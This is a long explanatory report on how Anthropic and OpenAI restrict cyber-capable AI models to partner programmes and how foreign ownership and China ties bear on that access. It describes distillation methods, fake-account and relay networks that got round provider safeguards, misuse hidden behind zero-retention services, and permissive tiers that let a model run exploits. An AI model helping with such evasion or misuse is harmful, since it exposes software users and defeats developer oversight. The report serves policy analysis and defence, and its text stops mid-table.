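# Foreign Ownership and China Ties in Access to Restricted AI Models

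## Partner programmes for restricted AI models, and where foreign companies come in

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers sell most of these models to anyone who opens an account and pays. During 2026, two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, held some models back from general sale and offered them only to organisations they had picked or vetted, an arrangement called a partner programme. Some of these organisations are foreign companies, with owners, investors and business ties that the developer did not choose and may not know about. In the best-known dispute, over alleged ties to China, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, SK Telecom, lost access to an Anthropic model in the same month that it joined (James 2026, *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center*).

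### Hosted access and model weights

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer, and can retrain it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. With hosted access, the developer or a cloud company keeps the weights and users send requests over a network, so the developer can log the traffic, block certain requests and close accounts.

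The programmes described here all use hosted access. Members of Anthropic's programme, for example, reach the model through Anthropic's interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. A foreign partner therefore never receives the model itself, and the developer can end the partner's access at any time. But the partner keeps the answers it has already received, including any software flaws and attack code in them. It could also use a large enough collection of answers for distillation, which means training another model to copy some of the first one's abilities.

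### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and declined to sell it generally because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also chained several flaws in the kernel of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

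To attack a system through a vulnerability, someone has to write an exploit, which is code that makes use of the flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into working parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete attack. They gave this ability as one of the primary reasons for a limited release.

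Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing Mythos Preview as formidable, so outside evidence matters. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, collects some of it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Mozilla tested the model on its Firefox browser and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier release with Anthropic's previous model. Reviewers, most of them at independent security firms, also examined 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as high or critical in severity. About 91% of the flaws were real, but only 62% deserved that rating.

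Attackers could use this skill as readily as defenders, and defenders need more time because the flaws they find must then be patched. Anthropic estimated that by late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, and 75 of those had been patched. Anyone else with the same model could find the remaining flaws in the meantime. Anthropic said it kept the model off the market because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June it predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months, so the restriction would only give defenders a head start.

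### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's partner programme for the model is Project Glasswing. It began with eleven outside launch partners (including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members were to use the model defensively, on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million received.

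On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) contains the fullest public account of how Anthropic chose them. The new members came largely from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many were vendors whose code many other organisations rely on. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on the code of each new member could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, though the company did not specify these in the announcement. Anthropic also wrote that the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with partners, the security industry and the US government, but the White House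 raised objections to widening access.

These criteria measure how much damage an attack on the member would do, not who owns the member or who could pressure it. A national telephone carrier scores very high regardless of who owns it, because millions of people depend on its network. Anthropic may well have looked into ownership privately, but an outside official could not have determined whether it had from its published reasons for admitting a company.

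The foreign members included companies, government bodies and international organisations. Hale (2026), in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*, reported that the British telecoms company BT was the first UK firm to join publicly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, also named the NATO alliance and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. According to Kim's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations including Korean firms and government*, the new members in South Korea reportedly included Samsung Electronics, the memory-chip maker SK hynix, SK Telecom and the Ministry of Science and ICT, which joined through the government's internet security agency. Officials can ask who owns BT or SK Telecom, but that question makes little sense for NATO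 or a ministry, where the concern would be which governments see the results.

Members also learn about flaws in other people's software. In May, Anthropic changed its terms so that members could share key findings outside the programme (Quartz, 2026). Lawmakers and others had argued that secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. One of them, Representative Josh Gottheimer, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. The change helps defenders who are not members, but it also means that findings can reach organisations that Anthropic has not vetted.

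On 6 October Anthropic relaunched its Cyber Verification Program with three levels, Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, and moved existing Glasswing members to Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's support pages, organisations that use its developer platform or Enterprise plan can apply for any level, while customers on smaller plans and individuals such as independent researchers can apply for Defense Access. A newer version of the model is open to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic now has to assess applicants as well as the list of about 200 organisations that it drew up itself.

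### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started by taking applications for Trusted Access for Cyber, which it introduced in February 2026. In April it announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company preferred objective criteria, such as identity verification and the know-your-customer checks that banks run, and wanted to automate them over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rollout to about 40 organisations. The contrast was partial, since OpenAI at first gave its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

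OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples of what each access level unlocks. In the first, a user asks for working exploit code for a flaw that is already public. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers defensive help, while the same model under Trusted Access writes the exploit. In the second, the user asks the model to run the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5 under Trusted Access declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the attack on a test system and returns details of the machine it has broken into. OpenAI noted that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable, so a partner at the top level mainly gains fewer refusals.

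OpenAI announced Daybreak, a wider cybersecurity initiative, on 11 May, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Daybreak Blue for general defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attack testing. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber only to Red members, according to The Stack. OpenAI's named foreign partners include the French consultancy Capgemini and the British firm NCC Group, and South Korea's science ministry joined a version of the programme for governments. The British security company Sophos belongs to both Glasswing and OpenAI's partner programme.

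An identity check can confirm that an applicant is a real person on a real security team, but it does not by itself show who controls the company that employs them. Both OpenAI, with its open programme, and Anthropic, with its short list of partners, therefore have to check separately for foreign ownership.

### The roles a foreign company can hold

A foreign company can deal with an AI developer as an investor, customer, reseller, supplier or programme member. These roles give it quite different kinds of power, but people tend to fail to distinguish between them in public debate, partly because one company often holds several at once.

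Owning a share of the developer may give an investor votes, information about the business or a board seat, depending on the terms. It does not give the investor access to a restricted model, but it can lead to a relationship with the developer. SK Telecom's chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, told reporters in June 2026 that being an early investor in Anthropic had given the company the chance to invest again, according to 안 (2026), in *SKT, 美 앤트로픽 추가 투자…"전략적 협력 이어갈 것"*. Kim went further, offering a journalist's interpretation that the place of Samsung and SK hynix in Glasswing was a natural extension of their investment. Anthropic's stated criterion was the harm an attack would cause, and both companies plausibly meet it regardless of their investment. Reviewers still have reason to ask whether investment played a part, because an outsider cannot easily tell.

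An ordinary customer pays for models on general sale and uses them with the standard safeguards in place. Its influence over the developer comes from the revenue it brings in, and is small unless it spends a great deal. A reseller stands between the developer and the end user, and may know things about that user that the developer does not. OpenAI warned in April that when access runs through another company's platform, it may have less direct knowledge of who is making a request, in what setting and for what purpose.

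In a narrower form of reselling, a security firm uses the restricted model to serve its clients but does not give them access to it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme of this kind, which now appears as OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. A partner can either build approved functions into a product or have its own trained staff operate the model and hand over the result. Anthropic took a similar route in August, when it put Mythos 5 into its own security product and announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that partners' tools would follow. A client who receives a list of flaws in its own network can do much less harm than one who can ask the model anything, so the vetting has to focus on the security firm.

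A supplier can have power over an AI developer without any access to its models. Samsung and SK hynix, which make memory chips of the kind that AI data centres need, joined Anthropic's funding round as "strategic infrastructure partners". A company in that position could delay deliveries or favour a competitor, and a hostile one could in principle tamper with hardware. A programme member, by contrast, can use the restricted model directly, even if it has no leverage over the developer.

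A programme member is harder to deal with if it is also a shareholder or supplier. A shareholder removed from the programme still keeps its shares, and a developer may hesitate to remove a supplier whose chips it needs.

### Two meanings of "limited partner"

The phrase "limited partner" is also confusing, because in discussions of AI access it can mean one of a small number of organisations given access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, for example, refers to OpenAI's early "limited partnership arrangement" for organisations. "Limited" here describes the number of places, and the members do not share profits with the developer or own anything jointly with it.

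In finance, a limited partner is an investor who puts money into a fund run by a manager, the general partner. The investor's liability is normally limited to the sum invested. A limited partner usually has no say in which companies the fund buys and no contact with their technology, though a side agreement can give it more.

Both kinds of partner can appear in a single case. Suppose a telecoms company belongs to an access programme, a private equity fund owns part of the company, and a Chinese state body has invested in the fund. The telecoms company can use the model. The state body is a limited partner in the fund, two steps away from the company, and whether its stake matters depends on rights written into contracts that the developer may never have seen. A report that a "limited partner" of the programme had Chinese money behind it could refer to either the company or the state body.

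### What a reviewer has to decide

In its account of Glasswing, Anthropic names two interests behind the restriction. One is the safety of software that everyone uses, which state-backed attackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia have threatened. The other is a "decisive lead" in AI for the United States and its allies. A foreign carrier that patches its network with Mythos plainly serves the first interest. An official who cares more about the second may still object if the carrier's staff or shareholders could pass what they learn to a rival state. For each role a company holds, the reviewer has to judge whether the company, or someone with power over it, could use the access against either interest. Neither the company's nationality nor the size of a shareholding is enough to settle this on its own.

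## What a foreign partner could do with access

A foreign partner's staff could use a restricted model to attack someone, pass their access or results to outsiders, or collect the model's answers for distillation. A government could also compel the partner to do any of these things. Developers have published a great deal about distillation, but nearly all of it concerns people who lied to get accounts. They have published almost nothing about misuse by members of partner programmes, which are less than a year old.

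### Using the model directly

An attacker inside a partner company would only need to ask the model to find flaws in software that the target runs, ask for a working exploit, and launch it from machines with no connection to the partner. Most of this would look like ordinary defensive work, because the partner and the target often run the same software. The developer would have a clear reason to step in only when someone asked for help with the break-in itself.

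Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes what attackers did with its weaker models. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI to rebuild its malware each time a security product detected it. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos-class models, but few people had access to them, so this is weak evidence about what a determined insider could do.

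The developer can monitor hosted access for misuse, but only as far as its contracts allow. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store their requests or the answers. Anthropic traced one platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where it does not offer Claude. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, and the platform used a zero-retention service to hide their requests. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days. In September Anthropic introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*.

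### Passing on access or findings

An employee can share a login or run requests for a friend without the company knowing. In April 2026, outsiders got into Mythos Preview with help from an insider, who apparently worked for an Anthropic contractor rather than a programme member. Fortune (2026) and The Next Web, both drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, described the outsiders as a private chat group that collects information about unreleased models. The group had used Mythos regularly since its release and gave Bloomberg a live demonstration, but had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond one vendor's systems. The group still had access two weeks after the launch, even though Anthropic could log traffic and close accounts.

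Findings travel more easily than access, since a description of an unpatched flaw fits in an email. The closest precedent is the Microsoft Active Protections Program, through which Microsoft tells security companies about flaws in its products before it publishes the patches. At least a dozen members were Chinese. Claims Journal (2025), carrying a Bloomberg story, recounts three episodes:

- In 2012 Microsoft accused a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, of breaking its non-disclosure agreement and exposing a major Windows vulnerability.
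- In 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers, which hackers then exploited around the world.
- In 2025 it investigated whether a leak from the programme had led to attacks on its SharePoint software. Those attacks breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft did not disclose its findings and said there were several theories about the cause.

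A 2021 Chinese law requires companies and researchers who find a vulnerability to report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours. A partner with security engineers in China might have to report a flaw that Mythos had found well before anyone had patched it. Microsoft dealt with this problem in July 2025 by reducing what it sends to members in countries with such reporting rules. Those members now get a general written description instead of code that demonstrates the flaw, and only when the patch comes out.

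### Distillation

To distil a model, a company writes many prompts that target the ability it wants, sends them to the model and saves the answers, ideally with the model's step-by-step reasoning. It discards the poor answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts and use the grades as a reward in training. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

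In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, which it based on network addresses, request data and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms.

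In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies, and most of the counts it gave were far higher.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
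|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The rows cover different periods, so they can't be used to compare the companies. The seventh company, SenseTime, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

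According to Anthropic, OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025, and Google published its own report on the subject in 2026. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but they did not allege in their summary that it had ordered them.

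China's commerce ministry replied that the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a June article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, who once led a research institute at SenseTime. Tian called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress.

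### What the exchange counts prove

Anthropic's counts are good evidence that someone sent a lot of organised traffic to Claude, fair evidence of who sent it, and poor evidence of how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

Many of the exchanges served purposes beyond simply collecting training material. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already harvested. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as its Kimi model's, saving at least some of them for training. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 ways of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning, and the vast majority failed.

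Outsiders have not verified the counts either. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think-tank that wants stronger protection against distillation, calls them "provider-reported allegations" in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It also cautions that even where Chinese models have caught up quickly, benchmark scores cannot show how much of the gain came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering.

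Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the harvested answers. Only the accused companies could do that with the real data. Anthropic ran its own distillation experiments and found significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. A distilled model could also help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the harvested answers contained little about either. These results make a sizeable gain plausible, but Anthropic gave no figures for it. The company also has a stake in the argument, since it supports export controls and has cited distillation as another reason for them.

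The NSA, CISA and the FBI went further and called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Some of their detail is hard to accept as written. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Both American models came out after mid-2025, and the original R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but in that case the dates they give are wrong.

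None of these campaigns went through a partner programme, and by September Anthropic had seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. A member could try to do so with a genuine account, and cost would not be much of an obstacle. At the member price of $125 per million tokens received, 150,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $19,000, plus a smaller charge for the prompts. Hiding the attempt would be harder, because the developer knows who each member is and roughly what it should be doing. But a company scanning a large body of code also sends thousands of similar requests, so a modest campaign might pass for normal work.

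### Relay services

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially supports users in mainland China. Users there can buy access to foreign models from relay services, also called transfer stations, which resell it through accounts they control. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Many relay customers have no interest in distillation. Chinese developers seek out American models because these models are better at coding, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026).

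The trade worries both the American and Chinese governments. The White House warned in April that Chinese entities were using networks of intermediary accounts to reach American models on a large scale. In June China's Ministry of State Security told developers that some relays store customers' data without adequate encryption, substitute cheaper models for the ones advertised, or contain backdoors into customers' computers.

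Some relay operators also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI laboratories. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had set up a relay through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The relay offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and none of MiniMax's, which suggested to Anthropic that its purpose was to harvest conversations. Martindale (2026) pointed out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that purchases of transcripts are harder to stop than direct querying. SenseTime's transcripts came from applications and routing services that had logged their users' exchanges. A partner that reached a model through a careless intermediary could unintentionally expose its conversations in the same way.

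### Compulsion and China's National Intelligence Law

To use a partner against its will, a government needs leverage over the company, a shareholder or an employee. That person or organisation must also have something useful to hand over, such as a login or a list of unpatched flaws. Many governments can order companies to assist their intelligence services, but American officials worry most about China.

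Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know of it. Intelligence bodies may require them to give "necessary support", according to China Justice Observer's summary (2020). Article 10 allows those bodies to use the means they need "domestically and abroad", according to a translation read out by a Canadian member of parliament (openparliament.ca).

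The broadest reading of these provisions is that they bind every Chinese citizen and company, wherever they are. The member of parliament took that view, as did *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Article 7 favours this reading because it makes no exception for people abroad. But Article 10 covers what the intelligence services may do in other countries, and does not by itself impose a duty on a company there. In 2018 lawyers from the Beijing firm Zhong Lun, writing in support of the telecoms manufacturer Huawei, told the US communications regulator that the law did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries outside China. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered that legal limits offer little protection in practice, because a Chinese company has no realistic way to refuse its government.

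Others have focused on people Beijing can reach more easily. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the law's duties "ill-defined and open-ended" and saw particular risks for the Chinese partners and co-workers of foreigners. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) was more guarded, saying that Chinese laws "may" compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist intelligence efforts.

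For most partners, the dispute over the law's reach abroad matters less than where their people and owners are. Under any interpretation, Chinese law applies to a Korean company's engineers in Shanghai. It also applies to a Chinese shareholder in the company, though the shareholder can pass on only what the company shares with it or what it has the power to demand. A majority-ownership test would miss both. The dispute matters more for a Chinese citizen who works in Seoul, but even then an official could pressure relatives in China without relying on Article 7.

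### How the form of access changes the risk

The same partner poses a different risk depending on who runs the model.

| Route to harm | Developer hosts the model | Cloud company or reseller provides access | Partner holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Developer can log requests, refuse them and close the account | Developer may not know who the user is | Nobody outside can see or stop the use, and the partner can remove the refusals |
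| Passing on access or findings | Developer can cancel a login but cannot recall findings | Another company's staff and customers could leak them | Partner can copy the whole model |
| Distillation | Developer can spot unusual volume | Traffic spread over several platforms is harder to connect | Partner can generate unlimited answers unseen |
| Compulsion | A government gets saved answers, and new ones until the developer closes the account | The reseller is a second company that a government can pressure | A government gets the model permanently |

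Cloud resale includes both major platforms and anonymous relays that exist to hide their customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host Claude for Glasswing members, know their large customers and can share information with Anthropic. But the networks that Anthropic exposed in February had spread their accounts across major cloud platforms and Anthropic's own service, so no single provider could see a whole campaign.

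### What ownership screening would have stopped

Checking who owned the members of a partner programme would have prevented almost none of the incidents reported in 2026. The distillation campaigns used false identities and resellers. Anthropic already refused to sell to companies in China or to their subsidiaries abroad, but it lacked a reliable way to tell who was behind an account. The people who got into Mythos Preview had help from a contractor's employee, and better control over vendors would have done more than checking shareholders. MiniMax's shell company is a partial exception, since a check on the owners of resellers might have exposed it if investigators could have traced the link.

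Microsoft's programme is the case where screening could have mattered. Microsoft had admitted the suspected leakers as members and knew they were Chinese. Excluding them would have prevented any leaks from them, though Microsoft has never publicly proved that the 2025 attacks began with a member.

These are only the incidents that left traces. A partner that handed a list of flaws to a government would leave nothing unusual in the developer's logs, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Attackers also look for the easiest way in. Zhipu first tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable model on general sale, but gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they judged the safeguards weaker. If developers get better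 at catching false accounts, a genuine partner's login will become more attractive to those they shut out.

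## Tracing who owns a partner

A company's shareholders are often other companies, which have owners of their own. To learn whether a foreign partner has Chinese owners, a reviewer has to trace these chains to the top and then decide how large a stake matters. Most written rules use a majority-ownership test, under which a company counts as foreign-controlled when foreign owners hold about half of it or more. Two reviewers applying such a test to the same list of shareholders can reach opposite answers, depending on how they count the stakes.

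### From the share register upward

A full review has four steps:

1. Identify the direct owners. The partner's share register lists them, and listed companies' large shareholders usually have to disclose their stakes once they reach 3% or 5%. A bank or nominee may appear on the register in place of the real investor, so the reviewer may have to ask the partner who that is.
2. Follow each chain upward. For every owner that is a company, find its owners, and continue until the chain ends in a person, a government or a listed company without a large shareholder.
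3. Add related holdings. One investor may own shares through several chains, and companies in the same group, relatives or investors with a voting agreement may act together.
4. Check voting and board rights. Some shares carry extra votes and others none, and a contract can let a small shareholder appoint directors or veto decisions.

Following chains of ownership is often the hardest part, because many countries keep the records closed. In 2022 the EU's highest court, ruling on a case from Luxembourg, ended the general public's access to registers of the people who ultimately own or control companies, known as beneficial owners. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners. A developer can't force a foreign company to disclose its owners, but it can refuse access until the company does.

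Even a complete list of owners can mislead. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has said that international investors own about 60% of it, so a reviewer who only added up shareholders' nationalities would conclude that it was mostly non-Chinese. Its top holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands. But ByteDance's headquarters are in Beijing, where Chinese law applies to its managers whoever the shareholders are. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on that subsidiary's board. A rule based on where a company has its headquarters covers ByteDance, which a rule based only on ownership percentages could miss.

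### Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule

Anthropic does not offer its models in China and certain other places, which it calls unsupported regions. Companies from these regions were still using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere, so in September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations whose ownership structures put them under control from these regions, wherever they operate. The ban, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, citing the Financial Times, listed ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies it could affect.

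The 50% line is therefore one case within a wider test of control. Anthropic can refuse a company in which Chinese owners hold 40%, but its announcement gives no criteria for judging control below 50%. The line also counts only stakes that companies hold. If a Chinese citizen personally owned 80% of a Singapore start-up, the line would not apply, and Anthropic would have to rely on the wider test.

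Anthropic based the rule on the risk of compulsion by governments like China's. It argued that companies find this pressure hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. A subsidiary abroad could use Claude to build products that end up serving China's military, or distil Claude to improve its parent's models. This argument assumes that Chinese pressure reaches foreign subsidiaries. Whether the National Intelligence Law reaches them is disputed, but the argument does not depend on the law's wording, because a government that can pressure a parent in Beijing can usually get what it wants from a subsidiary that the parent directs.

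The same reasoning doesn't particularly support 50% as the cut-off. A parent with 35% may direct a company if the other shareholders are small and scattered, and one with 55% may have signed away its right to appoint managers. A fixed percentage has the advantage that customers can apply it to themselves and Anthropic's sales staff can check it.

Anthropic estimated the policy's cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. The company had just reported annualised revenue of more than $5 billion, so the loss was probably a few per cent of that. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and a company that wants credit for its restraint has little reason to understate it.

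### The US government's 50% rules

The US government has two majority-ownership tests of its own, and both start from lists of named organisations.

The Treasury's test is part of its sanctions programme, under which Americans generally may not do business with a person or company the Treasury has blocked. The ban extends automatically to any entity in which blocked persons own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. Since 2014 the Treasury has added together the stakes of all blocked owners, even if they are unconnected. The test is based only on ownership. If a blocked person runs a company but blocked persons own less than half of it, the ban does not automatically apply, although the Treasury advises caution in dealing with the company.

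The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, which require a government licence before a technology goes to certain foreign countries or people. It keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for goods and technology that others can often buy without one. Until September 2025, a listing did not cover a company's legally separate subsidiaries, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign entity in which listed organisations own 50% or more, adding their stakes together as the Treasury does. It also made exporters responsible for tracing ownership. An exporter that knew a buyer had listed owners but could not work out how much they owned had to get a licence or find an exemption.

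The rule operated for about six weeks. The department suspended it for a year in November 2025, after trade talks between the US and China, as Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed four days before that, moved the date to 10 January 2027. The notice gives no policy reason for the delay, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected it with the trade truce. For now, a legally separate subsidiary of a listed Chinese company is again outside the restrictions unless it is on a list itself. A developer that used the Affiliates Rule as its standard for partners would have had to decide twice in fourteen months whether to keep that standard.

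The Treasury and Commerce Department tests cover far fewer owners than Anthropic's rule. They count only stakes held by organisations on the departments' lists, which do not include most Chinese companies. Anthropic counts any company headquartered in China.

### How the counting changes the answer

For the examples below, suppose that every Chinese owner is a company headquartered in China and is on the relevant US list.

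In the first example, a Chinese company owns 70% of a holding company in Luxembourg, which owns 60% of a partner. A reviewer can multiply the stakes along the chain:

0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42

By this method the Chinese company owns 42% of the partner, which is below half. The reviewer can instead follow majority control from link to link, as the Treasury does. The Chinese company owns a majority of the Luxembourg company, so the reviewer treats the Luxembourg company's entire 60% stake as Chinese, and the partner is covered.

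Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company's share of the partner's profits, while following control gives its voting power. Its 70% stake lets it choose the Luxembourg company's directors, who cast all of that company's votes, so it controls 60% of the votes in the partner. The gap between profit share and voting power widens with every added link. An owner with 51% at each of three links is entitled to about 13% of the profits at the bottom (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51) but can still win every ordinary vote. Following control is the better method for decisions about access to a restricted model, because they depend on who can give the partner's managers orders.

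Following only majority control can also miss a large owner. Suppose the Chinese company owns 45% of the Luxembourg company, which owns 60% of the partner, and the Chinese company also owns 30% of the partner directly. Multiplication gives it 27% through Luxembourg, which brings its total to 57%. A reviewer following majority control stops at the 45% link and counts only the direct 30%. A careful reviewer would do both calculations and look closely at any partner for which the results differ.

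Anthropic's rule covers indirect ownership but doesn't specify which method to use to calculate it. This matters little in the original Luxembourg example, because the Chinese company plainly controls the partner, so the wider control test would apply even at 42% ownership.

In the second example, two Chinese owners hold 26% and 25% of the partner, for a total of 51%. Under the Treasury's rule and the Affiliates Rule, their stakes count together whether or not the owners coordinate. If only the larger owner were on a list, only 26% would count and neither rule would cover the partner. Anthropic's reference to "companies", in the plural, suggests that it would also add the stakes, but it does not directly address unrelated owners. A test that required one controlling owner would miss this partner. If either owner sold 2% of the partner, the total would drop to 49% and the partner would no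 longer meet any majority test, so a developer has to repeat the check while the partner has access.

In the third example, one Chinese company owns exactly 50% of the partner. The US tests cover the partner because they apply at "50 percent or more", while Anthropic's ownership threshold is "more than 50%". The difference matters because joint ventures are often split evenly. Neither owner can outvote the other, but each can usually block decisions, and the Chinese side may well appoint half the board. Anthropic could still exclude the partner under the wider control test.

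Some rules set no minimum ownership percentage. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 on data centres that rent out advanced AI chips. The rule covers customers headquartered in China and customers "whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" China.

| Wording | 70% of a company that owns 60% | Two owners with 26% and 25% | One owner with exactly 50% |
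|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury rule and Affiliates Rule (now suspended): 50% or more, adding listed owners | Covered | Covered | Covered |
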